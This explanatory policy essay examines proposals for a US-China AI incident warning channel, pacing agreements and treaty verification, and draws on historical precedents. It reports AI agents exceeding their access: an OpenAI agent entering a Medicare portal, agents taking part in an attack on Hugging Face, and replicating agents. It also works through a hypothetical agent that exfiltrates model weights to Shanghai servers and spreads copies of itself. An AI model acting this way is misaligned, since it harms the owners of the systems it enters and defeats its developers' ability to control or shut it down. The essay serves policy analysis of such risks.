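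Others would set the threshold differently. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

If the Medicare statistics portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning. Chan's trigger and Elmgren and Koh's would not have, because the agent endangered nobody. Under the American proposal, the requirement would depend on whether reading a foreign government's non-public files counts as a national security event, and Beijing would probably think it does.

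Thresholds based on harm work poorly when an AI system escapes, because the system is easiest to stop early, when it may not have done any damage. A better trigger for this case would be the developer losing the ability to switch the system off, whether or not it has caused harm. This would produce few warnings at present, since nobody has reported a full escape. Triolo's broader trigger could produce many, which would embarrass the sender but also give officials practice. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency messages to provide that practice.

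A government can't warn others about an incident it hasn't heard of. Triolo says both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own and 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal, so a hotline between governments could easily have gone unused in both cases.

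Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and leave out accusations and intelligence. A useful message about an escaped agent would include the network addresses of the servers involved, whether the agent was still running, how to recognise other copies, and a telephone number for somebody who understands the model. The sender might hesitate to explain how the agent got in, because the recipient's hackers could use the same weakness before others repaired it. That explanation could wait, since the addresses alone would be enough to start shutting servers down.

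The recipient must be able to judge the message and act on it. For the US, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the CAC. Asia Society argues that neither country has an agency with both technical knowledge and authority. CAISI has the knowledge but can't control the release of models, and its position has been insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The Treasury has the authority to lead the talks, but only a small staff to coordinate everyone else. China also has no body with clear authority to judge the most capable models.

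The channel Elmgren and Koh propose would not oblige either side to do anything after a warning. That would make it easier to set up, because neither government would risk much by joining, but the two governments would have to make the most difficult decisions during an emergency.

### An American agent on Chinese servers

Suppose a laboratory in California discovers that an agent has copied a closed model's weights to servers rented from a cloud company in Shanghai. The copy is running and looking for more machines, but it has not damaged anything yet.

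If the laboratory tells the US government, officials have to decide whether to tell China, and the published terms set no threshold for doing so. They would have a strong reason to hesitate, because a warning would lead Chinese officials to the weights of a valuable American model and undermine export controls like those Washington placed on Anthropic's models in June. But the Shanghai company is best placed to switch off its own servers, and an American attempt to break in and delete the copy would look to China like an attack.

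Waiting is also risky, because the officials wouldn't know how many new copies the Shanghai copy was making. At the pace of Palisade's replicating agents, it would average between one and three a day, even if only 6% of its attempts succeeded. The real number could well be zero, since Palisade's agents had easy targets.

The public terms don't specify which Chinese office would receive a US warning at night, or who would then call the cloud company. Once the servers were off, the Americans would probably want the weights deleted immediately, while Chinese investigators would have a legitimate reason to keep a copy as their best evidence of what had been running in their country. The terms don't cover deletion, evidence or inspection.

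The laboratory could help without sending the model by sharing a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters derived from the weights file. Chinese companies could then search their machines for files with the same fingerprint. The search would miss any copy that the agent had altered, and finding no match wouldn't prove to the Americans that nobody had kept a copy.

China might not believe the warning. Its officials would see an American model probing Chinese machines and the American government saying nobody had ordered this. Elmgren and Koh would use other mechanisms for incidents that are clearly adversarial and attributed to a state, but the two governments might disagree about whether this incident was adversarial. An early warning would be more convincing than a late one, because a spy agency has little reason to report its own operation before the victim notices it. This seems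 the best argument for warning China quickly, even at some risk to the model's secrecy.

If the Shanghai company noticed the strange customer first, China would likewise have to decide whether to tell Washington. The published terms would not require it to, and its engineers might prefer to study the model quietly.

### Designs for a dialogue

The other proposals cover what the two governments should do between emergencies. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, IAPS) proposes a standing dialogue with groups of technical officials, company representatives and security specialists. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, IST, 2026) describes an April 2026 trip to Shanghai and Beijing, where the team presented IST's warning indicators for loss of control, and concludes that there was a basis for structured talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly,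 Mishra and Murphy, IST, 2026) calls for the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

| Proposal | What officials would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Send voluntary warnings of urgent incidents, and use the channel regularly to keep it working | No duty to send a warning or act on one |
| Godek and Elmgren | Agree on definitions and warning procedures, share information, and review incidents afterwards | Needs many agencies on both sides to cooperate |
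| Kelly and colleagues | Hold structured talks about loss of control, with warning signs as a possible common language | Careful users of the indicators can disagree about the level of danger |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange methods for testing models and keeping them under control | No negotiated commitments |

These proposals are fairly compatible. A government could begin with Brookings' technical exchanges, use them to agree on IST's warning signs, and turn to IAPS's channel when a warning sign appeared. However, Karson Elmgren helped write three of the four proposals in the table, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They differ most clearly on commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander reject even shared norms as an aim, whereas Godek and Elmgren want agreed notification procedures, which would be of little use if neither side felt bound to follow them.

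### How the precedents performed

The United States and the Soviet Union made one of the most successful agreements of this kind in May 1972, after years in which their warships had harassed each other and sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to stop simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, and to signal before dangerous manoeuvres. Naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to be there.

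The annual reviews are probably the part most worth copying, and Godek and Elmgren include something similar. But each navy could see what the other's ships were doing, so a captain who broke the rules had witnesses from the other side. A Chinese official can't watch an American laboratory's test and would have to rely on the laboratory's own logs.

Governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in 1986, after the Soviet Union failed to warn other countries about Chernobyl. A Swedish power station detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced anything. The convention, adopted five months later, requires a state to report an accident whose radiation might significantly affect another country. The report should include details such as the time, place, likely cause and nature of the release. The Soviet Union, China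 and the United States all joined. The state where the accident happened makes the first judgment about whether it must be reported, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

Its record is mixed. Japan began informing the International Atomic Energy Agency about the 2011 Fukushima accident on the day it started. But in the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported an accident. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The legal duty to warn didn't help when a government denied that there was anything to report. Other countries could still measure the radiation, but an AI system that had crossed a border might leave nothing to distinguish it from an ordinary intruder.

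The closest precedent for the US-China dialogue is less encouraging. In 1998 the two countries' defence ministries agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea, under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Godek and Elmgren use these talks as a model and argue that such dialogues can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and of some value to both sides. The talks have lasted, with interruptions, for more than 25 years. But they often turned into arguments about whether American military ships could operate off China's coast, and they didn't prevent a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft from colliding near Hainan in 2001. China cancelled the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024.

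Hotlines between the two countries have failed in similar ways. Elmgren and Koh report that calls from Washington went unanswered after the Hainan collision, and after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Calls on the line between the defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended that line in 2022, but Elmgren and Koh think it became unusable without ever being formally suspended.

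This record supports Elmgren and Koh's preference for civilian agencies, since China tends to cut military contacts to show displeasure. But civilian talks can be cut too, especially when they are part of trade negotiations. Military contacts are also recovering. Officers from both sides held a first meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the governments plan to sign a memorandum on the subject.

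American officials also helped an enemy keep its weapons under control. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that prevent anyone from using them without a code, and it made sure that the Soviet Union learned of the idea. Soviet engineers later developed their own locks. It is hard to establish how much the American information contributed, but the United States gave up little by sharing it, because locks on Soviet weapons protected Americans too.

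In the 1990s the Clinton administration considered sharing such technology with China but decided against it, partly for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. Laboratories would have a similar worry about sharing methods for controlling AI agents, since the details might reveal how their models work. The Soviet case suggests a compromise in which one side explains the principle and the other builds its own version.

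### Proposals to slow AI down together

A warning channel doesn't reduce the chance that a laboratory will let a dangerous system escape. Some people therefore want the United States and China to jointly slow development of the most capable models. They often call this pacing, as in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, and in the September essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. According to Lee, Amodei accepts that democracies can achieve only so much by slowing down alone, and wants an international safety regime that includes authoritarian states such as China.

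The governments would first have to decide what to slow. If they only delayed the release of new models, a company could keep using an unreleased model to help build the next one. A model could also escape before release, as OpenAI's research model did when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A limit on training would go further, but would restrict the work that companies compete over most fiercely.

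Former US official Chris McGuire wants an agreement that puts some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the dialogue at present. They prefer "parallel" action, a term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government takes precautions for its own reasons and tells the other about them. Parallel action doesn't require inspections, because neither side's promise depends on the other's. But it can include only what each government is willing to do anyway. If a government would slow down only if its rival did, the two would need an agreement and some way to check compliance.

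The most ambitious proposals are for a treaty on superintelligence. In November 2025 the nonprofit MIRI published a draft in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips. The draft acknowledges that the political will for this doesn't yet exist. VOA reports that in November 2026 US Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. An American law wouldn't bind developers in China, however.

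### What inspectors could and could not check

A limit on training is easiest to check when training needs many chips. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A good data-centre chip from that year does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day, so reaching the limit would take about 29,000 chip-days. The last column shows what happens if better methods cut the computing needed for the same result to a tenth.

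| Chips | Time to reach the limit | Time for the same result after a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100 | 9½ months | 29 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 6 months |

Ten thousand such chips and their cooling use about 14 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide, but a hundred use only about as much as a supermarket. Before the improvement in training methods, inspectors could catch any developer trying to train a model quickly by watching every site with more than 1,000 chips. Afterwards, they would have to watch every site with more than 100 for the same protection, and the treaty would need a lower limit too. A treaty of this kind could probably delay developers by some years, but each further improvement would make it harder to enforce unless it also restricted research on training methods.

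It would also do little about existing models. The open-weight models in the replication tests need no further training to run on somebody else's servers. Preventing their spread would require checking how people use chips, which would reveal much more about a company's business than checking the size of its data centre.

Chip exports complicate verification as well as diplomacy. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks so that neither subject blocks the other, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. That can work for warnings and technical exchanges, but not easily for a treaty that relies on counting chips, because inspectors would need to know where all the chips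 were. American companies have sales records for the chips they export, but not for the ones that Chinese companies make. Bessent says that China is ordering few of the best American chips it is allowed to buy because it is building its own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If that continues, the share of China's computing power that outsiders can count will shrink.

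MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see American pressure on open-weight models as an attempt to hold back its companies, and point out that the Trump administration encourages such models at home. They suggest that the two countries instead work together to make open models more secure. This is a sensible first step, though neither joint work nor a pacing agreement could withdraw the copies that people already have.

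Trump's position is the most immediate obstacle. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American technology to China while the United States was ahead. He put the American lead at a year or more. In Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Yet Mint reports that he told Fox News both he and Xi wanted regulations. These remarks are hard to reconcile unless he meant rules that each country sets for itself.

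McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that Washington and Beijing can agree on. He may be right about treaties and slowdowns. But the two governments have already agreed to set up an incident channel, and they could decide who answers it and what should trigger a warning without slowing AI research or selling chips.
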